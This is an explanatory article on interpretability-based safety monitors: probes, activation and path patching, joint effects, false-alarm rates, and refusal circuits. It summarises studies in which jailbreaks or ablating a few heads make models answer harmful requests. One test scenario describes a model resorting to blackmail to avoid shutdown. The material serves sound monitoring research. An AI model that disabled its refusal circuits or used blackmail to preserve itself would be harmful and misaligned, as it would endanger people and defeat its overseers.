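# Monitoring interactions among model components for AI safety

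## Components, activations and interactions in a language model

A safety monitor for a language model is a program that runs beside the model and raises an alarm when the model seems to be assisting with something harmful or otherwise going wrong. Some monitors read only the model's input and output text. Others read the numbers that the model computes in between. Among these, an activation monitor compares the internal state at some layer with the states that harmful requests usually produce, while an interaction monitor tracks how the parts of the model affect one another. Both use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals.

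### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is enough to show how a transformer works. The natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is very small by today's standards, predicts this word.

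The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. From then on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each later part of the model reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. For layer $l$, with $x$ standing for the stream:

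$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{l-1} + \text{Attention}(x_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The stream is therefore a shared sum, and whatever one part adds is available to all the parts after it.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much of each position's content the head copies into the stream at the current position. In the example, a few late heads at the final "to" put most of their weight on "Mary" (0.59 on average over prompts of this pattern) and copy the name forward. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies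 the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the values of its neurons, and multiplies those values by a second matrix.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts of this pattern, GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49% and rated it more likely than the other name 99.3% of the time. The logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favor logit difference over probability because components add to the stream and a logit is nearly a linear function of the stream. Adding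 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can measure or switch off separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. These architectural units are convenient but not natural, because a single neuron or head responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain. Researchers therefore also treat features as components. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to one recognisable concept. One way to obtain features is to train a transcoder, a readable substitute for an MLP layer. The transcoder's features can then serve as the nodes of an attribution graph, a map of influences for a single input.

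A circuit is a set of components and links that together perform one identifiable function. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Its main path has three steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads add a signal to the stream that this name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the final position, where it steers attention away from John. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name.

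### Links and joint effects

The word "interaction" has two meanings in this literature. One is a link, which is the influence of one component's output on another component. For example, the output of the S-inhibition heads enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers the weight that those heads put on "John". A drawing of the circuit shows this link as an arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name-mover heads.

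A joint effect is a matter of arithmetic. Let $E(A)$ be the drop in the output measure when a researcher removes component $A$, and $E(A,B)$ the drop when both $A$ and $B$ go. The joint effect is the part that the separate effects leave unexplained:

$$J(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

GPT-2 small contains backup name-mover heads, which do little while the regular name movers work and take over when those are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this kind of backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a name mover contributes 1.0 to the logit difference. Removing it alone lowers the difference by only 0.3, because the backup supplies 0.7. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the difference by 1.0, so the interaction between them is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.7. Testing the heads one at a time would reveal less than a third of their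 combined effect.

Joint effects can also be negative. If a task needs both $A$ and $B$, removing either one lowers performance by the full 1.0 and removing both lowers it no further, so the joint effect is 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −1.0. Components can also have a joint effect without a link between them. Two heads in the same layer cannot feed each other, because both read the stream before either writes to it, but they can be redundant if a later component needs only one of them. Wang and colleagues found something similar with the MLP layers. The model stayed good at the task when they removed any single MLP layer after the first, but could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

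### Changing a run to see what matters

To find out what a component contributes, researchers change it during a run and watch the output. The crudest method is ablation, which removes the component's contribution. Setting the activation to zero is simple but can mislead, since later components may rely on its average value as a constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead replaced the activation with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place but removes the information about which name it was.

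Activation patching is more selective. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the original and a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the first prompt again, replacing one head's output with the saved value and letting later layers recompute. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shrinks, that head carried information about what distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment does not detect components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that establish that a name should come next.

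The direction of the swap can change which components a test identifies. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which $C$ depends on $A$ and $B$. Copying an activation from the altered prompt into the intact run tests whether the intact activation was necessary, while copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. When $C$ needs both $A$ and $B$, the first test finds both and the second finds neither, because restoring one leaves the other broken. When either is enough, the results reverse. Testing single components in only one direction can therefore miss members of a circuit because of their joint effects.

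Studying the links between components requires a narrower intervention. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one term of that sum for one receiver without directly changing the input to any other. This is called edge patching. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes path patching as its extension to several edges. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit backwards from the output, which led them to the S-inhibition heads. Path patching can distinguish a case in which $A$ affects the output only through $B$ from one in which $A$ affects it directly and $B$ only boosts or dampens the signal. The two cases look the same under ordinary patching.

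All of this is slow, because exact patching takes a separate run for every component and every prompt. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. If $a$ is the actual activation, $a'$ the replacement and $M$ the output measure, then

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which $M$ changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. One backward pass, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every component. *AtP* (2024) reports that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all components on a pair of prompts.

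In a simplified example, a head's activation has only two numbers. Its actual value is (2.0, 1.0), the replacement is (0.5, 1.5), and the gradient of the logit difference at the actual value is (0.8, −0.4). The swap changes the activation by (−1.5, 0.5), so the estimated effect on the logit difference is (−1.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = −1.4. If the logit difference was 3.5 before the swap, the estimated value after the swap is 2.1. If an exact rerun gives 2.6, the true effect is −0.9. The estimate gave too large a drop because it assumed the slope stayed constant, while the real response curved.

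Errors of this size are common. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with exact patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, using open models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by the estimate. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearities further down the network, so examining the component itself cannot reveal it. For links, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak match between estimated and exact effects (an R² of 0.27), with the estimates too large by a factor of about two.

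A few exact measurements, made where they help most, can partly correct the errors of attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task. On factual completion, corrections learned from a few measured prompts reduced the error in estimated average effects by 75% to 79%.

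Better estimates of single effects still leave out joint effects. The formula is a linear approximation, so when two components are changed together, it gives the sum of their separate estimates and therefore an estimated joint effect of zero. Zhang and Wang note that patching components simultaneously adds cross terms between pairs of them. The number of these terms grows with the square of the number of components, so a full survey of joint effects takes a lot of compute even with approximate methods.

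### What a monitor does while the model runs

A deployed monitor computes a score from the current run, since there is usually no time to run experiments. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor triggers a refusal, a block, a closer check by a larger model, or a review by a person.

For an activation monitor the score typically comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that fed into probes now running in Gemini. The simplest is a linear probe. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at one middle layer,

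$$\text{score} = \sigma\!\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j\right)$$

Here $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels on a set of harmful and harmless prompts. If the average of $w \cdot x_j$ over a prompt is 3 and $b$ is −1, the score is $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88, so the prompt passes if the threshold is 0.9.

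The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the other cases to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Their probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed how the probes combine scores across tokens.

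A probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses that information to produce its answer. Ferrando and colleagues stress this limitation, which is one reason for interest in monitors that follow the computation itself. Like a probe, an interaction monitor computes a score and compares it with a threshold, but it takes different inputs, such as attention weights between positions, the strengths of links in a graph, or products of activations that serve as proxies for joint effects. Many monitors of both kinds learn from labelled examples of harm. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid the need for such examples by flagging outputs that come from an unusual internal process.

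### Accuracy figures and rare harms

Papers usually summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

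Unlike AUROC, FPR@95 uses a threshold. It is the share of good cases that the monitor flags by mistake when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the bad cases, so a lower value is better.

Both figures are shares within a group, and in deployment the groups differ greatly in size. For example, a service might receive a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and use a monitor with an FPR@95 of 5%. If the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99, which would look excellent in a paper. The monitor catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, or 49,995 requests, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% to bring false alarms down to roughly the number of real ones, and an AUROC gives almost no information about how many harmful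 requests the monitor would still catch at that rate.

One monitor tested in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) checked an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, after the agent had read a tool result with malicious instructions planted in it. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. Gao treats the sample as too small for firm conclusions, but a high AUROC is compatible with catching nothing. If 6% of good cases score above every bad case and the rest score below, the AUROC is 0.94 and a 5% threshold catches no bad cases. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless model updates shifted the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC changed little.

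A monitor may check an agent many times during one task, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Gao calculates that if checks are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after ten checks and a 64% chance after twenty. The threshold therefore has to limit false alarms over whole tasks, and the test data must consist of whole tasks too. He also calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless tasks, not counting the tasks needed to measure how many harmful ones the monitor catches.

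## Why the same components can produce different behaviour

Take two small imaginary models, A and B. Both contain a harm detector D, which reads 1 when a request is harmful and 0 when it is not, and a context feature J, which reads 1 when the request arrives in some unusual context. Both also contain a refusal unit R, which adds up its inputs and sets the probability of a refusal:

$$R = 3D + wJ - 1, \qquad P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(R)$$

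The link from J to R has strength $w$, which is 0 in model A and −4 in model B. The models are otherwise identical.

| Request | D | J | R in A | A refuses | R in B | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary context | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Harmful, ordinary context | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Harmless, unusual context | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | −5 | 0.01 |
| Harmful, unusual context | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |

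Models A and B behave alike in an ordinary context. For a harmful request in the unusual context, A refuses with probability 0.88 and B with probability 0.12. D and J equal 1 in both models, so a monitor that reads only these two components cannot distinguish the models.

R itself does differ, so a probe on R would detect the outcome, but it would not reveal the cause. In B, R is low both for the harmful request in the unusual context (−2) and for an ordinary harmless request (−1), so the two look similar from R alone. The terms of the sum distinguish them, because D contributes +3 and J contributes −4 in the first case, while neither contributes in the second.

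A and B differ by a link. Whether D and J also have a joint effect depends on how the output is measured. In B, removing D lowers R by 3, removing J raises it by 4, and removing both raises it by 1, so the effects on R add up and the joint effect is zero. The joint effect on the probability of refusal is about 0.50, because σ is nonlinear.

### Harm-detection heads and refusal heads

Real chat models seem to divide the work in a similar way. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for the two jobs in six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that have the same length and differ in a harmful word, for example a request for instructions on making a "bomb" in one and a "model" in the other. A harm-detection head should attend to the word when it is harmful and ignore its replacement. The score for head $h$ is therefore

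$$\text{score}_h = \text{average over pairs of } \big[a_h(\text{harmful}) - a_h(\text{neutral})\big]$$

where $a_h$ is the attention weight that the head puts on the changed word from the last token of the prompt. A head that puts 0.30 on "bomb" and 0.05 on "model" gets 0.25 from that pair.

Refusal heads act later, while the model writes its answer. To find them, Chu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over each response and subtracted the average for neutral prompts from the average for harmful ones. This gives a refusal direction for each layer, and a head counts as a refusal head if its output points strongly along that direction. They call MLP neurons that pass the same test safety neurons. These neurons cannot retrieve information from the harmful word earlier in the text, but they can strengthen a signal already in the residual stream.

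The first intervention was ablation. Setting the top-scoring detection heads to zero sharply reduced what the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction, while zeroing the same number of random heads hardly changed it. Zeroing the safety neurons reduced it even more. So the refusal heads depend on the other two groups, but ablation alone can't show whether the detection heads send them a signal or both sets of heads respond to something earlier.

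Chu and colleagues therefore swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts of a pair. If refusal heads depend on detection heads, putting the neutral output into the harmful run should weaken the refusal signal, and the reverse swap should strengthen it. The second and third columns below show how much of the harmful–neutral gap each swap accounted for.

The remaining columns come from a different experiment, which doubled the output of the top 3% of detection heads, of refusal heads, or of both. They show how often the models gave a safe response under ADV-LLM, an automated method for generating jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse). The last column gives the joint effect of doubling, calculated from these rates in the same way as the joint effect of removal.

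| Model | Neutral output into harmful run | Harmful output into neutral run | Safe, unscaled | Detection doubled | Refusal doubled | Both doubled | Joint effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | 14% | 37% | 54% | 89% | +12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | 10% | 79% | 57% | 92% | −34 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | 9% | 26% | 16% | 48% | +15 |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | 10% | 17% | 26% | 41% | +8 |
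| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 12% | +7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | 8% | 50% | 15% | 19% | −38 |

In every model, adding the harm signal to a neutral run had a larger effect than removing it from a harmful run, as would be expected if other components also carry the signal. Removing the detection signal changed almost nothing in Llama 3, unlike in the other five models, even though Llama 3 has detection heads and refusal heads by the same definitions. Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or that the signal partly bypasses these heads. The gap between harmful and neutral runs is also much smaller in Llama 3, so effects measured as a percentage of that gap are less reliable.

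The joint effects also differ. In Qwen3, doubling the detection heads raised the safety rate by 42 points and doubling the refusal heads raised it by 7. If these effects were additive, doubling both would have brought the rate to 57%, but it reached 19%, a joint effect of −38 points. Llama 2's negative joint effect is less informative because its separate gains would have added up to more than 100%. The small positive joint effects may be noise, because each combines four rates, and in a related test of the unscaled models the rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points. Qwen3's joint effect is too large to be explained by this variation.

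When Chu and colleagues also multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5, Mistral's safety rate under ADV-LLM rose from 48% to 68%, while Llama 3's fell from 89% to 27%. Llama 3 even began to answer some plain harmful requests it had always refused. Scaling too strongly can reduce safety too. In Llama 2, scaling the detection heads by 2 and the refusal heads by 4 cut the safety rate under GCG, another automated attack, from 55% without scaling to 5%. The model may break down at that strength.

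With the best combination for each model, the method raised the safety rate in all six models against new GCG attacks created for the edited models. The rate rose from 77% to 98% in Llama 3 but only from 10% to 18% in Guanaco. Five of the six also refused more harmless requests that look harmful, and in Mistral the share refused rose from 32% to 48%. A list of detection and refusal heads was therefore useful in every model, but it was not enough to predict the effect of changing two groups at once.

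### Harm features that stay active when refusal fails

In model B, D still reads 1 when the model complies. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, report something similar in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They paired harmful requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions that succeeded. About 10,000 attempts gave only 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

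Researchers traced a refusal direction from a middle layer back to the earlier attention heads, and measured how far each head's output at the end of the prompt pointed along it. They kept the heads that clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests and checked how a successful jailbreak changed their output along this direction. Most stayed about the same, but 21 heads became weaker and 17 became stronger in Llama 3, while 20 became weaker and 19 became stronger in Llama 2. The weakened heads are mostly in the first four layers and the strengthened ones mostly in layers 5 to 12.

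The overall harm signal weakened but did not disappear. The average size of the middle-layer heads' activations fell from 0.397 to 0.222 in Llama 2 (44%) and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama 3 (28%). Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced the average by a further 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so these heads supply only part of the remaining signal. The average is a rough measure of the surviving harm signal because it uses absolute values, which count activity for and against refusal alike.

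Yin and colleagues tested whether the weakened heads matter for refusal by suppressing them on plain harmful requests. Llama 3 went from answering almost none of the requests to answering 99.5%, and Llama 2 went from almost none to 83.7%. When they suppressed random heads instead, the models answered 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. Suppressing the weakened heads is therefore enough to make refusal fail, although real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

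Yin and colleagues also separated the effect of the original request from that of the text the jailbreak adds. The request affected both groups of heads about equally. The added text pushed the weakened heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the strengthened heads up by about the same amount. In the worked example's terms, J has a negative link to some components and a positive link to others. Yin and colleagues leave the question of how information flows between the two groups to future work.

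Reading activations can work well for a monitor that only has to recognise harmful requests. Yin and colleagues built a detector that combines the activations of many components and needs no training. They scored it by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. Across ten test sets, it averaged 0.888 on Llama 3, compared with 0.797 when the model's own refusals were counted as detections and 0.880 for WildGuard, a purpose-built safety classifier. On Llama 2 it reached only 0.752. A detector of this kind can recognise a harmful request without predicting whether the model will comply.

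Yin and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 have almost the same numbers of weakened and strengthened heads. In Chu and colleagues' swapping experiment, however, removing the detection signal accounted for 30.3% of the gap in one model and 0.7% in the other. We would expect this pattern if the models had similar parts with different connections, but the evidence is suggestive at most because the studies define their heads differently.

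A single model's behaviour can also change while its components stay the same. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) found in four open models that the circuits for successful and failed refusals shared all their MLP layers and differed in a few attention heads. Attribution graphs can trace such differences feature by feature on a single prompt.

### How researchers locate a safety circuit

The studies above begin with a guess about what a component should do and search for components that fit. Another approach is to remove components and see whether refusal suffers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, introduced a score called Ships (Safety Head ImPortant Score) for this purpose. For a harmful query $q$ and a head $h$,

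$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{KL}\big(p(q)\,\|\,p_{-h}(q)\big)$$

Here $p(q)$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, $p_{-h}(q)$ is the distribution after ablating the head, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For simplicity, suppose that the next token either begins a refusal or does not. The score is about 0.01 if the ablation lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.90 to 0.85, and about 0.79 if the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30.

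The score reflects any change in the model's output, including a change to nonsense. Zhou and colleagues argue that a change most likely means a shift towards compliance, because an aligned model refuses harmful queries so consistently. Ablating the top-scoring head raised the share of harmful queries answered from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 7B and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on the same base model.

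A second version of Ships works on a whole dataset. It collects the final-layer activations for all harmful queries, finds the main directions in which they vary, and measures the angles by which these directions turn when a head is ablated. The search algorithm Sahara uses this version to build a group of heads in steps:

1. Start with an empty group.
2. For each head in the model, ablate it together with the heads already in the group and compute the score.
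3. Add the head that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat until the group has the chosen size, usually no more than five.

Sahara chooses heads one at a time, so finding a group of three among the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B takes about 3,000 evaluations. Testing every possible group of three would take about 178 million. However, Sahara can miss some joint effects, because it detects them only between a new head and those it has already chosen. When heads can compensate for one another, as some do in GPT-2 small, testing one alone may show little effect, so the search may not pick the first of them.

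Ablating larger groups of heads added little in Llama 2. On one set of malicious instructions, ablating one head raised the share of answered queries by 63 points, three heads raised it by 72, and five by 66. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating too many heads makes the model produce nonsense, which counts as a failure to answer. The type of ablation mattered much more. These results come from forcing a head to spread its attention evenly over the text. Shrinking the heads' output towards zero raised the share by only about 2 points on average. The two methods had hardly any heads in common among their top ten, so which heads count as safety heads depends on the ablation method. Zhou and colleagues take the difference between the methods as a sign that the heads mainly pick out harmful content. Evenly spread attention may also do damage of its own by feeding misleading content to later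 layers.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, object that searches of this kind are slow and unstable and tend to return isolated components instead of a complete circuit. SafeSeek gives every head or neuron a switch $m_u$ and adjusts all the switches together by gradient descent. In its basic form it minimises

$$D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{\text{masked}}\big) + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

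The first term keeps the reduced model's output close to the full model's, and the second penalises every component that stays on, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Gradient descent can't directly optimise switches that are either on or off, so SafeSeek uses on-or-off values when it runs the model and treats them as continuous when it computes gradients. Because it updates all the switches together, it can in principle find redundant components that a greedy search would miss.

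To study refusal, SafeSeek trains one set of switches to isolate the safety circuit and another to keep everything else. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.9%, while scores on general tests fell by a few points. When Yu and colleagues instead kept only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons, no harmful request succeeded, and they conclude that this small circuit is sufficient for safety. The evidence for that is weaker, because the reported figure is the rate of harmful answers. A model that has lost around 99% of its components might give no harmful answers because it can no longer answer anything.

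The circuit is also not unique. Removing only neurons, 0.32% of them, had almost the same effect as removing the mixed set, with 96.1% of harmful requests succeeding. Removing only heads, 8.89% of them, let 60.2% succeed. The paper's main experiments do not compare SafeSeek directly with Sahara, so its claimed advantage over greedy search has yet to be demonstrated. Yu and colleagues call the result a circuit, but the switches act on components, so they identify a set that matters together without showing which component feeds which.

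### What a feature feeds

Two components that look alike may have different effects because their outgoing links differ. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tests this idea on features from a transcoder. Researchers usually interpret a feature from the texts that activate it most and the output words it directly promotes. For the question "What is the color of grass?", two features looked almost the same by both measures, and both seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

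The two features feed different features. The one with no effect mainly feeds features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The other feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". In a follow-up test, the prompt asked for the hexadecimal code of green instead, and suppressing the feature that previously had no effect changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

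To see whether this generalises, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. With only the activating texts, it scored 0.457. Adding downstream features to the texts alone helped more than adding promoted words did (0.381 versus 0.446). Using all three gave the best score, 0.355, which is still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

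In one test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, but it normally refuses. The researchers had found several features related to desperation. Most fed into features about discussing desperation, and only one fed into features that suggested acting on it. That feature was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. A monitor for desperate behaviour would do better to watch that feature than every feature that responds to the topic.

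Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The sample has only ten groups, which the researchers chose because similar-looking features had different effects, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The links are also averages over many texts, so they show what a feature usually feeds, which may differ from what it feeds on a particular prompt.

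### Fine-tuning that re-uses components

Models A and B could be the same model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Developers routinely fine-tune models, and they may keep using a monitor built before the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mostly changes the connections between existing components, the monitor will still find the components it was built to detect.

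Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, examined this with five kinds of arithmetic problems and open models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters. The models were initially poor at these problems. On one addition and subtraction task, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79%. At several points during training, the team scored every link with a version of attribution patching and took the top 5% as the circuit.

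Wang, Hu and colleagues then counted how many components and links entered or left the circuit from one point to the next, as a share of the number at the start. On the three tasks they compared most closely, links changed at two to three times the rate of components. Most of the link changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. They contrast this with earlier studies of tasks that models could already do well, where fine-tuning mainly strengthened the existing mechanism and added some attention heads.

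Part of the difference may come from the counting method. A component has many links and stays in the circuit as long as one of them is in the top 5%, so a head could lose most of its links and still count as unchanged. The link scores are also estimates from attribution patching, which introduces errors.

A follow-up experiment gives some independent support. The team fine-tuned the model again with a method that trains a small number of added parameters, and gave more of these to the five layers whose links had changed most. Accuracy on the addition and subtraction task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the extra parameters. The changes in links therefore contained information about where learning takes place.

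None of this shows that safety circuits change in the same way. Chu and colleagues analysed each model at a single point in time and leave open how further training affects its safety circuit. SafeSeek offers indirect evidence. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be more helpful and measured its share of harmless responses to a standard set of harmful requests. The share fell from 95.0% to 89.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to about 94.0% when they froze the safety circuit. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusal somewhat even though nobody was trying to remove it, and most of the loss came from changes to the small set of components in that circuit.

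### When similar components do imply similar behaviour

If two runs of one fixed model have the same residual stream at every position after some layer, everything that follows is the same, because the same weights process the same numbers. The strength of each link is a property of the model, and a probe can learn its effects from examples. In model B, a probe on D and J trained on a record of past refusals would learn that J counts strongly against refusal, but only if the record included cases where J was active. If all the training examples came from ordinary contexts, the probe would have no evidence about J. A probe on D and J would also fail if it were trained on A and then used on B.

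Models with similar components also behave similarly when the links that differ between them are not in use. A and B respond identically to ordinary requests. Of the six models that Chu and colleagues tested, all except Guanaco gave safe responses to 99% or 100% of plain harmful requests, but under the GCG attack the safe response rates of those five ranged from 27% to 72%. Agreement on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that two models work alike, especially since different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

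A component's distance from the output also affects how well its activation predicts the model's behaviour. Little computation remains after a feature that directly promotes the word "green", so its activation is a good guide to what the model will write. The same holds for R in the worked example. A harm detector in an early layer is followed by many layers that can pass on, weaken or cancel its signal. Monitoring later components is more reliable, but it reveals less about why the model is about to refuse or comply, and the information arrives later.

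Models with a common origin can also differ in safety, even when many of the same attention heads are important to safety in each. Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the most important safety heads of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, which share a base model, but before any ablation Llama 2 answered 4% of harmful queries and Vicuna 27%. In another experiment, they replaced the attention weights of the safety-trained Llama 2 with those of the base model, which had had no safety training. The combined model was almost as safe as the original. The same attention weights can therefore be used in a model with safety training and in one without it, and most of what the training added must be in the other weights.

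## Measuring joint effects with paired ablations and polynomial probes

Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.90, and two of its attention heads can compensate for each other. Removing either head alone lowers the probability to 0.85, and removing both lowers it to 0.20. Each head seems to contribute 0.05 when tested alone, but removing both reduces the probability by 0.70.

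Four runs are enough to measure the joint effect of a pair. With $f$ as the output measure,

$$I_{12} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{without 1}) - f(\text{without 2}) + f(\text{neither})$$

which here is 0.90 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.20 = −0.60. This is the joint effect $J(A,B)$ from the introduction with its sign reversed, because $f$ measures what is left after an ablation and $E$ measured what was lost. A negative value now means that the components can replace each other, and a positive value means that they need each other.

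The advantage of this form is that the joint effect becomes the weight of a product. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when a head is present and 0 when it is absent. Then

$$f = 0.20 + 0.65x_1 + 0.65x_2 - 0.60\,x_1x_2$$

reproduces all four runs exactly. Without the product term, the formula would give the intact model a refusal probability of 1.50. Researchers can estimate such terms offline, from thousands of ablations, or build them into a probe that multiplies activations while the model runs.

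Backup heads are common enough to affect ablation results. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name-mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this circuit to test search methods, which are given the three name movers and must find the eight known backups among the remaining heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs among ten heads of GPT-2 small. Heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while the most interdependent pair was an S-inhibition head and an earlier head with a different role. Redundancy also occurs in safety-relevant behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), found three heads in two layers that can substitute for one another.

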